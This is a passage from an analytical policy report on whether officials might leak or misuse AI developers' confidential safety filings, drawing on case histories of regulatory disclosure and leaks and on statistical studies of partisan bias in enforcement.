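No one has proved in any of these cases that an official used a company's confidential filing to punish it for its views. The allegation against Vullo comes closest, but her department may have found the infractions she allegedly offered to ignore through its own investigation rather than in Lloyd's filings. The cases do show that the separate steps are possible. Officials have searched private records, privately pressured companies and publicly announced which opinions they disliked, and few of them faced consequences. In several cases they used little or no secret information, because a pending merger or an expiring licence gave them enough power.

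These cases cannot show how common political enforcement is. They became known because an official spoke publicly, a recorder was running or a victim had the money to sue for years. Such a list probably leaves out officials who quietly dropped cases against friendly companies, which makes political enforcement look rarer than it is. It probably also leaves out the many regulators who treated a loud critic's violation like any other, and that omission makes political enforcement look more common than it is. A handful of famous cases is not enough to tell which error is larger.

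## Case histories: leaks and threatened disclosure

Confidential files usually get out because an official releases them to gain something, an employee thinks the public ought to see them, or an office sends them out by mistake. Any of these can hurt the company that wrote the files. But a file gives leverage only to someone who can offer to keep it secret, so the argument about leverage depends on officials releasing information for advantage. The best evidence that they do comes from China, while the well-documented American cases are mostly employee leaks and mistakes.

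### The Chinese regulator and state television

On 9 November 2011 an official from China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) announced on state television that her agency was investigating two state-owned companies, China Telecom and China Unicom. She said they had discriminated against rivals in the prices they charged for internet access, and that fines could reach 8 billion yuan. The NDRC enforced the pricing rules in China's antitrust law. The law let the agency decide whether, when and how to reveal an investigation, and it usually revealed very little.

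The legal scholar Angela Zhang (2018), in *Strategic Public Shaming*, asked why the agency sometimes did the opposite. She collected the ten investigations of listed companies that it had opened and closed by the end of 2015, which involved 95 companies. She searched Chinese news databases to find out who first revealed each investigation. She also interviewed NDRC officials, lawyers and scholars, all anonymously.

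The agency itself had gone to state media in three of the ten cases, which involved the telephone companies in 2011 and infant formula makers and Shanghai gold retailers in 2013. It had met strong resistance in all three. Other ministries had opposed the telephone investigation, and officials told Zhang that they used television to turn the public against the companies and make it harder for those ministries to interfere.

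The agency was more likely to keep quiet about companies that cooperated. It announced its decision against the liquor maker Maotai only when the case was over, and a local office removed it from its website overnight. The agency waited more than nine months to disclose a decision against insurers in Zhejiang. An investigation of five state-owned airlines was reported only in an obscure magazine for price officials. Xu Kunlin, the head of the antitrust bureau, said on television that many companies had asked for this discretion because they feared a "double penalty" of a fine and a damaged reputation.

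The infant-formula case allows the closest comparison, because the agency treated eight companies differently in one investigation. An NDRC official told Zhang that the publicity depended on how well each company cooperated, and that Biostime had defended itself most fiercely. To measure what the publicity cost, Zhang estimated how each share normally moved with the market over 120 trading days, and used this to predict its return on the days around the announcement. The difference is the *abnormal return*:

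abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return),

where *α* and *β* describe the share's usual behaviour. The last column of the table adds up these differences over three trading days.

| Company | Named on state television | Named in the *People's Daily* | Fine, as a share of revenue | Abnormal return over three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biostime | Yes | Yes | 6% | −22% |
| Mead Johnson | No | Yes | 4% | −5% |
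| Abbott | No | Yes | 3% | −2% |
| Dumex (owned by Danone) | No | Yes | 3% | −1% |
| Fonterra | No | No | 3% | 0% |
| Wyeth (owned by Nestlé) | No | Yes | None | 0% |
| Meiji | No | No | None | 0% |
| Beingmate | No | No | None | +11% |

Biostime lost about 4.4 billion yuan of market value in those three days, 27 times its eventual fine of 163 million. Shares in Beingmate, another Chinese company that sold almost nothing but infant formula, rose, probably because investors did not know that the NDRC was investigating it too. They fell once Beingmate admitted this. When the NDRC announced the fines in August, Biostime received the heaviest, but its shares rose 7% that day, apparently because investors had feared something worse.

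The figure of 27 is probably too high. Hong Kong's stock exchange was closed on the day of the broadcast, so the three-day window for Biostime starts on the last trading day before it. The shares fell 9% on that day, which the broadcast cannot have caused unless the news had already leaked. Biostime had disclosed the investigation earlier. Excluding that 9% fall, the loss is 13%, or about 16 times the fine. But the shares dropped another 19% on the day after the window closed, so a short window also leaves out some of the damage.

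Publicity depended less on cooperation than the official suggested. Wyeth cooperated well enough to escape a fine, but the *People's Daily* still named it. Abbott and Fonterra received the same fine for the same stated reasons, and the newspaper named only Abbott. The agency also said that Biostime's violations were severe and that the company had failed to correct them, which could explain both the publicity and the fine. Zhang acknowledges that one cannot tell from the share prices how much of the effect came from shame and how much from the expected cost of fines and price cuts.

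Still, companies seem to have concluded, as the agency wanted, that a vigorous defence was unwise. Lawyers cited the three cases to warn clients against one, and Zhang found that companies rarely mounted one afterwards. When regional offices investigated carmakers in 2014, the companies admitted fault and cut the price of parts before any decision. Fear of a bigger fine could also explain this, since antitrust agencies in many countries reward cooperation.

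The NDRC avoided the blackmail paradox because publicity helped it mainly while a company resisted. Its approach may also have depended on Xu, who left the bureau in 2015 after a promotion and whose successor was less keen on the tactic. China merged its three antitrust agencies in 2018, according to Marquis's *Angela Zhang on why the West should pay more attention*.

This is the strongest evidence that officials can use disclosure to make companies compliant, but it differs considerably from an American governor leaking a safety filing. The NDRC revealed that an investigation existed but published no company documents. It wanted companies to stop fighting the investigation, and nobody suggests that Biostime had criticised the government. State media broadcast what the agency gave them. An American Attorney General who wanted the same effect on Larkfield's reputation could simply announce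 an investigation under her own name.

The size of the company also matters. Abbott, Danone and Nestlé earned only about 5 to 7% of their revenue in China, and their shares barely moved. If a developer is one division of a much larger company, the parent's share price, at least, would probably react more like Nestlé's than Biostime's.

### No proven case in a democracy

No public record appears to prove that an official in a democracy leaked a company's confidential filing to reward or punish it. Bill Pulte made his mortgage accusations publicly, and against individuals rather than companies. The closest recent dispute about a company involves the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which holds large amounts of confidential data from drug makers.

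George Tidmarsh ran the FDA's drug centre for about three months in 2025. On 29 September he wrote on LinkedIn that Lupkynis, a drug for kidney disease caused by lupus, had "significant toxicity" and that nobody had shown it to provide a direct clinical benefit, as Fierce Pharma's *FDA official challenges safety, efficacy of Aurinia lupus med* reported. The FDA had approved the drug in 2021. Shares in its maker, Aurinia Pharmaceuticals, fell sharply. Tidmarsh deleted the post and said it expressed his personal views, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aurinia Sinks After FDA Official Questions Its Drug in Post* (2025).

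Aurinia accused Tidmarsh of "a longstanding personal vendetta" against its chairman, Kevin Tang, a former colleague of his. The Pharma Letter's *FDA drug chief quits amid lawsuit and internal tensions* (2025) reported that the company sued for defamation on 2 November, claiming that the post had cut its market value by more than $350 million. Tidmarsh resigned the same day. The government had put him on leave the Friday before over what it called concerns about his personal conduct.

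Tidmarsh has since given a very different account in his own lawsuit, filed in late October 2026. He accuses Aurinia and Tang of defaming him, and alleges that Vinay Prasad, who then ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, solicited the accusations that led to Tidmarsh's ouster. BioCentury's *Former CDER Director Tidmarsh says Prasad orchestrated ouster* notes that he makes the claim about Prasad "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiff suspects but cannot yet prove.

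Even if everything Aurinia says is true, this would not be the kind of strategic leaking a developer might fear. The post questioned whether the evidence for an approved drug was good enough, which doctors can debate from published trials, and reports of the dispute do not say that it revealed anything from the company's files. The alleged grudge was also personal and unconnected to the company's politics. The episode does suggest that an official's opinion can move a share price without revealing a secret, because investors assume that he knows something. Larkfield could suffer in the same way if the head of the New York office said in public that its safeguards worried him.

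No such leak has been proven, but some may have stayed hidden because the leaker and the reporter both have reasons to keep quiet. Employees who leak large numbers of files are easier to find, partly because the government wants to find them.

### Employees who leaked

Charles Littlejohn worked for a contractor to the U.S. Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Prosecutors said he had applied for the job to get Donald Trump's tax returns. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he searched an IRS database with deliberately broad terms to hide which taxpayer he was interested in. In 2019 he gave Trump's returns to the *New York Times*. The next year he gave the non-profit news organisation ProPublica the tax records of thousands of the wealthiest Americans.

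The *Times* reported in September 2020, shortly before the presidential election, that Trump had paid $750 in federal income tax in both 2016 and 2017. ProPublica showed how little tax some billionaires paid compared with the growth of their fortunes. Most of what ProPublica described was legal, so the people exposed faced embarrassment more than prosecution. Larkfield would be in a similar position if someone leaked the lawful but embarrassing lines in its filing.

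Prosecutors charged Littlejohn in September 2023, about four years after the first leak. Public accounts do not make clear how investigators identified him. He pleaded guilty to a single count. On 29 January 2024, Judge Ana Reyes gave him the maximum sentence of five years and fined him $5,000. She also questioned why he had faced only one charge. Anchorage Daily News' *Ex-IRS contractor who leaked Trump’s tax returns sentenced to 5 years* (2024) reports that the theft was described in court as "the biggest heist in IRS history". According to LAist, Rick Scott, a Republican senator whose records were among those taken, also complained about the single charge.

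Some victims could afford to sue. The hedge-fund founder Ken Griffin sued the IRS for failing to protect his records. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the case led to subpoenas for ProPublica and five of its journalists in August 2023. Griffin settled in 2024, and the IRS publicly apologised to him and the other taxpayers, but the apology could not make their information secret again.

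The other large leak is closer to the AI filings because it involved reports that companies had to write about risks in their own business. A bank that suspects a customer of moving stolen money or committing a crime must send a highly confidential suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury. Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, gave about 2,100 of these reports to BuzzFeed News, according to Nicodemus, the editor of the trade publication Compliance Week.

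Investigators found Edwards much sooner than Littlejohn. Her disclosures led to about 12 articles in a year, some about Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman. The Hill's *Former US Treasury official sentenced to six months in prison* reported that agents of the Treasury's inspector general noticed a pattern of leaks that began in October 2017. The authorities arrested her a year later. She had a flash drive that appeared to contain the reports. A leaker who supplies a steady series of stories gives investigators many more chances to identify the source than an aide who passes on one page of Larkfield's summary.

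Edwards pleaded guilty in January 2020. According to American Banker's *Ex-Fincen advisor sentenced to six months for Manafort leak*, she said in court that she had repeatedly tried to report wrongdoing inside the Treasury and to Congress before she went to the press. The judge sentenced her in June 2021 to six months in prison and three years of supervision.

BuzzFeed had by then shared the reports with journalists around the world, who published them as the FinCEN Files in September 2020. The reports described more than $2 trillion in transfers that banks had flagged as suspicious, according to OCCRP's *FinCEN Files Whistleblower Handed 6 Month Sentence* (2021). Many of the stories were about banks that had reported a customer and then kept moving the customer's money, and the main evidence was the banks' own filings. But a report records only a suspicion, and banks that wrote detailed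 reports gave journalists more material than banks that ignored suspicious activity.

Neither Littlejohn nor Edwards is known to have asked for anything from the people they exposed, so neither had leverage over them. Still, "on principle" doesn't fully describe their motives, since Littlejohn went looking for one politician's records. Leaks like these also weaken an official's threat to disclose information, because it could come out even if the official stays silent.

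The two American employees who leaked went to prison, while Xu Kunlin, a Chinese official whose agency's disclosures served its own purposes, was promoted. This is roughly what Pozen's theory of leaks predicts, but three cases are too few to test it. The prison sentences are also weak evidence of what would happen to a Governor's aide who leaked with his superiors' approval.

### Files released by mistake

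California used to require every charity that raised money in the state to send the Attorney General a tax form, Schedule B, with the names and addresses of its major donors. State rules made the form confidential. Two conservative charities, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation and the Thomas More Law Center, refused to hand over the names because their supporters had received threats. When the state threatened them with penalties, they sued.

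The New York Times reported that during the case the charities discovered about 1,800 of the confidential forms on the state's website. Officials said they had posted the forms inadvertently and promptly corrected the mistake, and they described new security measures. But the charities were still finding forms online on the eve of the trial, and some had been there since at least 2012. An outsider could reach confidential files by changing one digit in a web address.

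The state had also made little use of the forms. The trial judge found that its investigators had relied on them in only five of about 540 investigations over ten years, and could not identify one in which having the form beforehand had helped. According to Faegre Drinker (2021), a law firm, the state's reasons for collecting them from all charities were convenience and the risk that a charity asked for its donor list would realise it was under investigation and destroy evidence.

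An appeal court accepted this in 2018 and called the risk of accidental disclosure "slight", according to EPIC's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Becerra (Harris)*. On 1 July 2021 the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*. It held that the state's interest in catching fraud did not justify demanding donors' names from every charity when the state used so few of them. Chief Justice Roberts added that having to give their names to officials can discourage people from joining a cause even if the public never sees the list.

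The Campaign Legal Center's *Supreme Court Strikes Down California Reporting Rule Preventing Charitable Fraud and Self-Dealing* sides with the state, arguing that regulators need such private reports to enforce the law. The ruling would probably not help Larkfield much, because it protects people's freedom to associate, and a summary of a model's risks does not reveal who supports a cause. Nobody proved that California had used the forms to punish conservatives. But the case does show that a state office can promise secrecy in good faith and still put the files on the internet. An office that collects four summaries a year from each developer and seldom reads them would run the same risk for as little benefit.

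The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) made a larger mistake, but with better consequences. It collects reports of deaths and injuries from manufacturers, hospitals and consumers. Before it releases information that identifies a manufacturer, section 6(b) of its governing law requires it to take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair. Manufacturers can object. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CPSC Section 6(b) Data Handling* (2019) explains that companies will report more if they do not fear a public backlash. Supporters of confidential AI filings might make a similar argument.

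The agency's staff repeatedly forgot or did not know to remove manufacturers' names when answering routine requests for data. In early 2019, the magazine Consumer Reports noticed that a file it had received linked the deaths of at least 19 infants to the Rock 'n Play Sleeper, an inclined cradle made by Fisher-Price, and similar sleepers made by Kids II. The agency had warned parents about inclined sleepers in May 2018 but had not named any products.

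The magazine asked the agency and the company for comment on 1 April. The agency's lawyers told the magazine to destroy the data and publish nothing. On 5 April the agency and Fisher-Price issued a joint warning that mentioned ten deaths. The magazine replied that it knew of at least 29 deaths, and the company then confirmed about 32, while denying that its product had caused any of them. The magazine published its investigation on 8 April. Four days later Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million sleepers.

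The recall probably would not have come that week without the mistake, since the company and the agency had known about some of the deaths for years. By the end of 2019, investigators and parents had linked inclined sleepers to at least 73 deaths. The House Oversight Committee (2021) concluded that Fisher-Price had been able to override the agency's attempts to release important safety information. Here the confidentiality rule protected a company's reputation while parents kept buying a dangerous product. A leaked AI filing could conceivably do similar good if, for example, it revealed that a developer was running a model with safeguards it knew were inadequate.

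The release also shows how hard it can be to tell an accidental disclosure from a deliberate one. A senior agency official told Senate staff that the disclosures might not have been accidental. The official suspected the acting chairman, Ann Marie Buerkle, of improperly coordinating with other commissioners and perhaps with Consumer Reports. An outsider might well have believed this, because the data were so relevant to an ongoing dispute about infant sleepers.

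Two investigations found otherwise. The employees who had sent the data told the Senate staff that nobody had trained them in the confidentiality rule or told them to break it. The CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Regarding the 2019 Clearinghouse Data Breach* (2020) blamed "mismanagement and incompetence" and found no evidence of a deliberate release. The agency had counted between 29 and 36 recipients since 2017, but auditors who searched its emails back to 2010 found 556. An official who wanted to hurt Fisher-Price would have had no reason to send other companies' data to hundreds of people.

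The agency had to notify about 11,000 manufacturers. The same carelessness could have hidden a real leak, because hundreds of unauthorised employees could open the shared drive and nobody kept proper records of what information left the agency.

### Reports that have largely stayed secret

Some collections of sensitive reports have lasted for decades without a scandal of this size. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report dangerous mistakes, including their own, and have submitted more than two million reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it because pilots had been reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

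To get this protection, a pilot who breaks a rule by accident sends NASA a report within ten days. NASA analysts may call the pilot with questions, then remove names and other identifying details from the report. They return the part of the form that identifies the pilot, who keeps it as proof of having reported. If the FAA discovers the violation from another source, it still records the violation but normally waives the penalty. FAA rules also forbid the agency to use the reports in enforcement, except reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

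NASA says that the system has never revealed a reporter's identity in breach of its promise. Outsiders cannot fully check this. They can read many of the reports in a public database, but NASA first removes the details that would show whether a leak had occurred. Complaints would provide some indirect evidence of a leak, since a pilot who saw his own report used in an FAA case would have every reason to object, and often a union lawyer to help him. If an analyst privately tipped off an inspector, the leak would be much harder to detect.

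After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant about every two years and grades it from 1, the best, to 5. The companies' chief executives learn one another's grades in private, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Staff of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission may read the inspection reports, but the commission does not publish them. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold other safety reports that the institute had given it voluntarily, partly because the institute might otherwise stop sharing them.

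Secrecy here has been good but imperfect. In 1988, after the government had shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators slept on duty, the institute's scathing criticism of the company that ran it became public. The head of the company retired that year. Nobody outside the industry can count smaller leaks, since the institute does not publish its grades and companies have little reason to report a breach. The record is harder to check than NASA's, because NASA has a public database and many people who filed reports and could object.

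Neither system is much reason to trust an office that knows which company wrote a report and answers to a politician. NASA cannot fine a pilot, and the nuclear institute belongs to the companies it grades. A state could copy part of NASA's design by giving the files to a body with no power to punish and no stake in the Governor's disputes. It could not easily copy NASA's removal of names, because there are so few large developers.

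## Statistical studies of political bias in enforcement

Researchers have compared how agencies treat hundreds or thousands of companies with different political ties to measure how often officials favour their friends or punish their critics. Most studies find some favouritism, but the estimates vary widely in size and reliability. Most also concern leniency towards companies that support a politician, so they are less useful for predicting what would happen to a developer like Larkfield if it criticised one.

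### Why donors are hard to compare

Researchers can test for political bias by checking whether companies that give money to politicians pay fewer fines, but the results are hard to interpret because companies choose when to give. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are CEO Political Donations Linked to the Risk of SEC Enforcement Actions?* (2022) reports that chief executives' personal donations were 88.9% higher in years for which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of listed companies, later identified misconduct in the company's accounts.

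About half of SEC investigations involve companies that lobby, according to *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. About a quarter involve companies with an active political action committee (PAC), a fund that collects money from a company's employees and gives it to candidates. Both shares are more than double those for companies in general. Companies may donate because they fear investigation, so a higher rate of investigation among donors would not by itself show that donations attract investigators.

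Studies can also overstate political bias. Large companies are more likely to donate and can afford better lawyers, so they might pay lower fines without any help from a politician.

### Elections that could have gone either way

In *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021) studied how officials enforced the Clean Air Act, the main American air pollution law, against listed companies from 1980 to 2010. They compared donors whose candidates had narrowly won with those whose candidates had narrowly lost.

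Suppose two chemical companies each give $5,000 to a different candidate for the same seat in Congress, and one candidate wins by 50.5% to 49.5%. Rain in one town on election day could have decided a race that close. If the winner's donor then pays lower fines, its size and its lawyers are unlikely to be the reason, because the election changed neither. One pair of companies isn't enough evidence, since one of them may have had a leaky plant that year, but such differences should roughly cancel out over many elections.

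The study applied this idea in four steps:

1. It kept only the House and Senate races that the winner took by less than five percentage points. The average margin was about 34 points, so only about 8% of races qualified.
2. For each company, it counted the candidates in those races whom the company's PAC had supported over the previous two years, and worked out what share of them had won. A company that backed three narrow winners and one narrow loser scored 0.75.
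3. It checked that companies had not simply predicted the results. Winners of the close races had received about half of the corporate donations, whatever their exact margin.
4. It compared each company's penalties in the following year with the same company's penalties in other years, after allowing for changes that affected every company at once.

In symbols, the last step estimates *b* in

penalties next year = *a* + *b* × win share + company effect + year effect + other factors,

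where penalties are on a logarithmic scale. The estimate of *b* was −0.139. Win shares had a standard deviation (a measure of how much they typically varied) of 0.322, so a company whose share rose by that much could expect its penalties to change by

e^(−0.139 × 0.322) − 1 ≈ −4.4%.

For a company whose close-race candidates all won, compared with one whose candidates all lost, the reduction is about 13%.

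The 4.4% estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, as the paper's figures imply a 95% confidence interval from almost nothing to about 8.5%. The percentage is also rough. At most about 11% of the yearly company records can have included any penalty, and because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added one to every figure before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, the estimate depends partly on whether the fines are counted in dollars or in thousands of dollars.

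Political ties made no detectable difference to how often officials investigated or inspected a company. Officials seem to have favoured connected companies later, when deciding whether to impose a penalty and how large to make it. The penalty stage is the relevant one for Larkfield, which discloses its late safeguard to officials in its own filing before anyone investigates.

Heitz and colleagues used readings from air monitors within two miles of the companies' plants to test whether the favoured companies were polluting less, and found no clear difference for any pollutant they examined. They also found that penalties rose again after a politician whom a company had supported lost office.

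Two of their other results deserve less weight. In 27 close special elections, which fill a seat after a member dies or resigns, backing the winner was associated with penalties about 59% lower. That result has the same sign as the main estimate of 13%, but the two are hard to reconcile, and it comes from a much smaller sample. They also report that only ties to Republicans reduced penalties, but the estimated effects on penalty amounts were nearly identical for the two parties, with the Democratic estimate less precise.

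### Securities and banking

Studies of the SEC mostly rely on weaker comparisons. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that companies with long-term ties through donations and lobbying were less likely to face SEC enforcement, and paid lower penalties when they did. The data covered more than 7,300 corrections that companies made to their published accounts between 1996 and 2006, according to the International Business Times. Donations to politicians with power over the SEC and payments to lobbyists who had once worked there were the most effective, which makes it less likely that donors fared better merely because they were well run. *Negation of Sanctions* (Fulmer, Knill and Yu, 2022) found a similar association for individuals. Executives who had committed fraud received lighter civil and criminal sanctions if they had made political contributions.

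One rival explanation is that the SEC dealt with problems at connected companies earlier. Its staff review companies' published reports and send letters with questions. Audit Analytics' *Is the SEC Captured?* summarises research by Heese, Khan and Ramanna, who found that connected companies received more substantial reviews, which took longer and more often involved supervisors. If those reviews fixed problems before they became cases, connected companies would receive fewer penalties even without favouritism.

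Legislators may protect a local company even if it never gave them anything. Mehta and Zhao (2020), in *Politician Careers and SEC enforcement against financial misconduct*, found that members of the congressional committees that oversee the SEC were 31% more likely to lose re-election after a local company faced enforcement for financial misconduct. Companies in those members' districts faced fewer SEC actions and smaller penalties than others, and the timing of announcements around elections looked opportunistic. But legislators often seek seats on committees that matter to industries at home, so the companies in these districts may already be unusual.

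The largest estimate comes from Thomas Lambert's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (2019), which found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against American banks that lobbied. Lobbying might help legitimately, by giving regulators information that clears a bank. Lambert thought this unlikely because the lobbying banks were riskier and performed worse than the others. He also tried to isolate differences in lobbying that were unrelated to a bank's condition. But examiners' ratings are secret, so outsiders have to judge a bank's health from its public accounts, and a bank that looked risky in those accounts may have satisfied the examiners who saw its files.

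Much less is known about state Attorneys General, who enforce the American AI acts. Wiedemann (2022) examined company contributions to their election campaigns and found only small, statistically insignificant correlations. He treated these only as a starting point, because they have the same problems as a simple comparison of donors with non-donors. They therefore give developers little reassurance.

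Political incentives can also distort enforcement even when no politician has ties to the company. *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement* covered 8,677 listed companies from 1985 to 2017. It found that the probability of enforcement against foreign companies rose by 20% in the year before an election, but did not rise for American companies. Foreign companies employ fewer voters, which may make them politically safer targets.

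### Leniency or punishment

If officials fine 10% of their supporters who break a rule and 20% of everyone else who does, they are being lenient to supporters. If they instead fine 30% of their critics and 20% of everyone else, they are punishing critics. A study that compares only supporters with critics would find a gap in both cases but could not show which group was treated unusually. A company that has stayed neutral has no leniency to lose, so speaking out makes it more likely to be fined only if officials punish critics. A company that already enjoys leniency could lose it by speaking out, so leniency can also discourage criticism.

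The close-election study compares the winners' supporters with the losers' supporters, so its results could reflect leniency toward the first group or harshness toward the second. The rise in penalties after a friend left office suggests that earlier leniency had ended, but it could also mean that the friend's successor held a grudge.

The best attempt to separate the two is *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which examines a benefit that officials could grant or refuse, rather than the enforcement of a rule. From 2018 the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on most imports from China and let companies apply for exemptions, one product at a time. The Office of the US Trade Representative alone decided the applications. The study covers 7,015 applications from listed companies, of which the office approved 14.6%. It counts donations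 to Republicans, who controlled the executive branch, separately from donations to Democrats. The donations come from the 2016 election cycle, at least two years before the tariffs, so companies could hardly have given the money to win exemptions.

A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans was associated with a 3.94-percentage-point higher chance of approval, and the same increase in donations to Democrats with a 3.40-point lower chance. For a company with $10 billion of assets, one standard deviation is about $60,000 to Republicans and $17,500 to Democrats. Per dollar, the drop associated with giving to Democrats was therefore about three times as large as the rise associated with giving to Republicans. The researchers also estimated from share prices that an approval added about $51 million to the value of the median company. At that value, a 3.4-point drop costs about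 $1.7 million per application, roughly a hundred times the $17,500 donation.

The calculated margin of error on the Democratic figure is about one point either way, but the true margin is probably wider. The calculation corrects for links between applications in the same batch, and that correction does not work well with only four batches.

Companies that gave to Democrats may also have differed in other ways. Fotak and colleagues controlled for product type, industry and state. They also excluded Republican states, in case the office was shielding those states from Chinese retaliation, and separately compared companies that had asked about the same product and received different answers. The pattern held each time. However, about three-quarters of the donors' applications came from companies that gave to both parties, so the "opponents" in this study were mostly companies that also gave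 to Republicans.

An inconsistency in the paper lowers confidence in its details. The paper states that the office almost never exempted products covered by "Made in China 2025", China's plan for its high-technology industries, but its own averages show that 62% of the approved applications were for such products, against 35% of the rejected ones. The political results do not depend on this, because they also appear in a version of the analysis that leaves out the Chinese plan.

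Other findings are evidence against a simple exchange of favours. Companies that had donated to Trump's inauguration did no better than others. An exemption also covered every company that imported the product, so officials could not help a supporter without also helping any opponent that bought it. The Cato Institute cautions in a summary that the findings cover a single administration.

*Partisan Regulatory Actions* (Pandey, Shen and Wu, 2024) deals more directly with enforcement. It covers 1,568 SEC investigations opened between 2001 and 2015, and 699 public accounting cases from the same years. It classes a company as "misaligned" if its chief executive donated mostly to one party while the other party held the majority of the SEC's five seats. The SEC was more likely to investigate misaligned companies. It was no more likely to bring a public case against them, but it sought harsher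 penalties when it did.

Investigations of misaligned companies also ended more often without a public case, although these companies were no more likely to misstate their accounts. This would be expected if officials opened weaker investigations against opponents. Simon Business School's *Partisan regulatory actions* reports that lawyers in the more partisan SEC offices were more likely to be promoted, which would give career staff a reason to follow the commissioners' preferences.

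Policy priorities could produce much of the same pattern. A Democratic majority might care more about the accounts of oil companies, whose executives tend to be Republican, and a Republican majority about some other industry. The study controls for lasting differences between industries, but that does not remove differences that change with the majority. Its data also end before March 2025, when the commissioners took back from their enforcement director the power to open formal investigations. More recent cases might look more partisan, because political appointees now have more direct control over which investigations are opened.

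Researchers have looked for bias in corruption prosecutions for longer, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Partisan bias in securities enforcement* notes. In 2009, the political scientist Sanford Gordon published a test based on the idea that a biased prosecutor will take a weak case against an opponent but only a strong one against an ally. If so, the opponents who end up in court will receive lighter sentences on average. He found this pattern in federal cases under both Bill Clinton and George W. Bush. The lighter sentences moved from Republicans to Democrats when the presidency changed hands, which would not be explained by one party's officials committing smaller offences. Gordon thought his results might overstate the bias under Clinton and understate it under Bush.

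| Study | Who is compared | Main estimate | Leniency or punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heitz and colleagues | Donors to narrow winners and to narrow losers | Penalties 4.4% lower per standard deviation; 95% range from about 0 to 8.5% | Could be either |
| Correia | Companies with and without political ties | Fewer actions and lower penalties | Mostly leniency |
| Mehta and Zhao | Companies inside and outside overseers' districts | Fewer actions and smaller penalties | Leniency |
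| Lambert | Banks that lobby and banks that do not | 44.7% less likely to face action | Leniency |
| Fotak and colleagues | Applicants by donations to each party | 3.94 points higher for Republican money, 3.40 lower for Democratic | Both |
| Pandey and colleagues | Companies whose chief executives back the SEC's minority party, and others | More investigations and harsher penalties, but no more public cases | Could be either |
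| Gordon | Officials charged by their own party's administration and by the other's | Lighter sentences for opponents | Could be either |

None of these studies measures criticism. Donations are easier to study because each has a date, an amount and a recipient, but an official might resent criticism on television more than a donation. Larkfield's risk from speaking could therefore be larger or smaller than any figure in the table.

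### The tax agency's lists

Two audits of the Internal Revenue Service show how easily a partial set of files can mislead. Certain kinds of tax-exempt status allow only limited political campaigning, so the agency had a legitimate reason to look for political groups among applicants. After members of Congress passed on complaints from conservative groups, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in May 2013 on how the agency had looked for them.

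The inspector general found that staff had picked out applications with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in the name, labels conservative groups used. Many of these groups then waited a very long time for a decision and had to answer unnecessary questions, some about donors. The inspector general blamed ineffective management. Officials said nobody outside the agency had influenced the criteria, but many people took the report as proof of a campaign against conservatives.

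The auditors reviewed 298 applications that staff had set aside as potentially political. Of these, 96 had one of the three conservative labels in the name, and the report did not sort the other 202 by their politics. In June 2013 the inspector general told Congress that every application with one of those labels had received the extra scrutiny. Six of the 20 applications with "progress" or "progressive" in the name had also received it.

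In 2017 the inspector general published a second review, covering 2004 to 2013. It found that staff had also used terms associated with the left, including "Progressive", "Occupy" and "ACORN", the name of a community-organising network. Some of the groups these terms identified had also faced long delays and unnecessary questions.

The second review made it less likely that the agency had campaigned against one side, but it did not establish that the agency had treated both sides equally. Six out of 20 is a much lower rate than 100 percent, but 20 applications is a small number and a group's name is a poor guide to its politics. The first audit was accurate about the conservative groups, but its readers wrongly assumed that groups outside its focus had fared better. Larkfield could make the same mistake if it knew that the Attorney General had sued three critics but not how she had handled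 everyone else.

### What would link bias to confidential filings

Even a proven link between political ties and enforcement does not show that officials relied on confidential filings, because they may have learned of the violations from an inspector, a rival or a newspaper. None of these studies examined officials' use of such filings; they analyzed public donations, fines, court sentences, tariff applications and corrected accounts.

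Some evidence suggests that officials are more partisan where outsiders cannot watch. Pandey and colleagues found partisanship in the choice of whom to investigate, which the SEC can keep secret, but not in the decision to bring a public case. They also cite research that attributes the SEC's thorough reviews of politically connected companies to its practice, since 2004, of publishing its review letters. In the same years as the Chinese tariffs, the Commerce Department handled requests for exemption from steel and aluminium tariffs. It published applications, invited objections and worked under an inspector general's oversight. Fotak and colleagues examined 14,671 of those requests and found no effect of donations or lobbying, but the department approved almost 89% of them, which left less room for favouritism. The pollution study is evidence against the idea that secrecy increases partisanship,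 since bias appeared in the penalties rather than in the less visible choice of whom to investigate.

To test the role of filings directly, a researcher would need every filing a state received, including those that led to no action. For each one, the researcher would need to know which violations it disclosed, who opened it and when, and what officials did next. The researcher would also need a dated record of each developer's statements about the government. The SEC study used investigation records that other scholars had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The state AI acts exempt the filings from state public-records laws, so a similar study would probably need the state's cooperation.

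With such data, the most useful comparison would be between violations that only a filing revealed and violations that newspapers had already reported. If officials sued critics more often than other companies over the first kind but not the second, they would probably be using the filings to target critics. If the disparity were the same for both kinds, officials would be biased but would not need the filings. An access log might settle a single case faster if it showed, for example, that the Governor's aide had opened Larkfield's summary the morning after the company's chief executive appeared on television.

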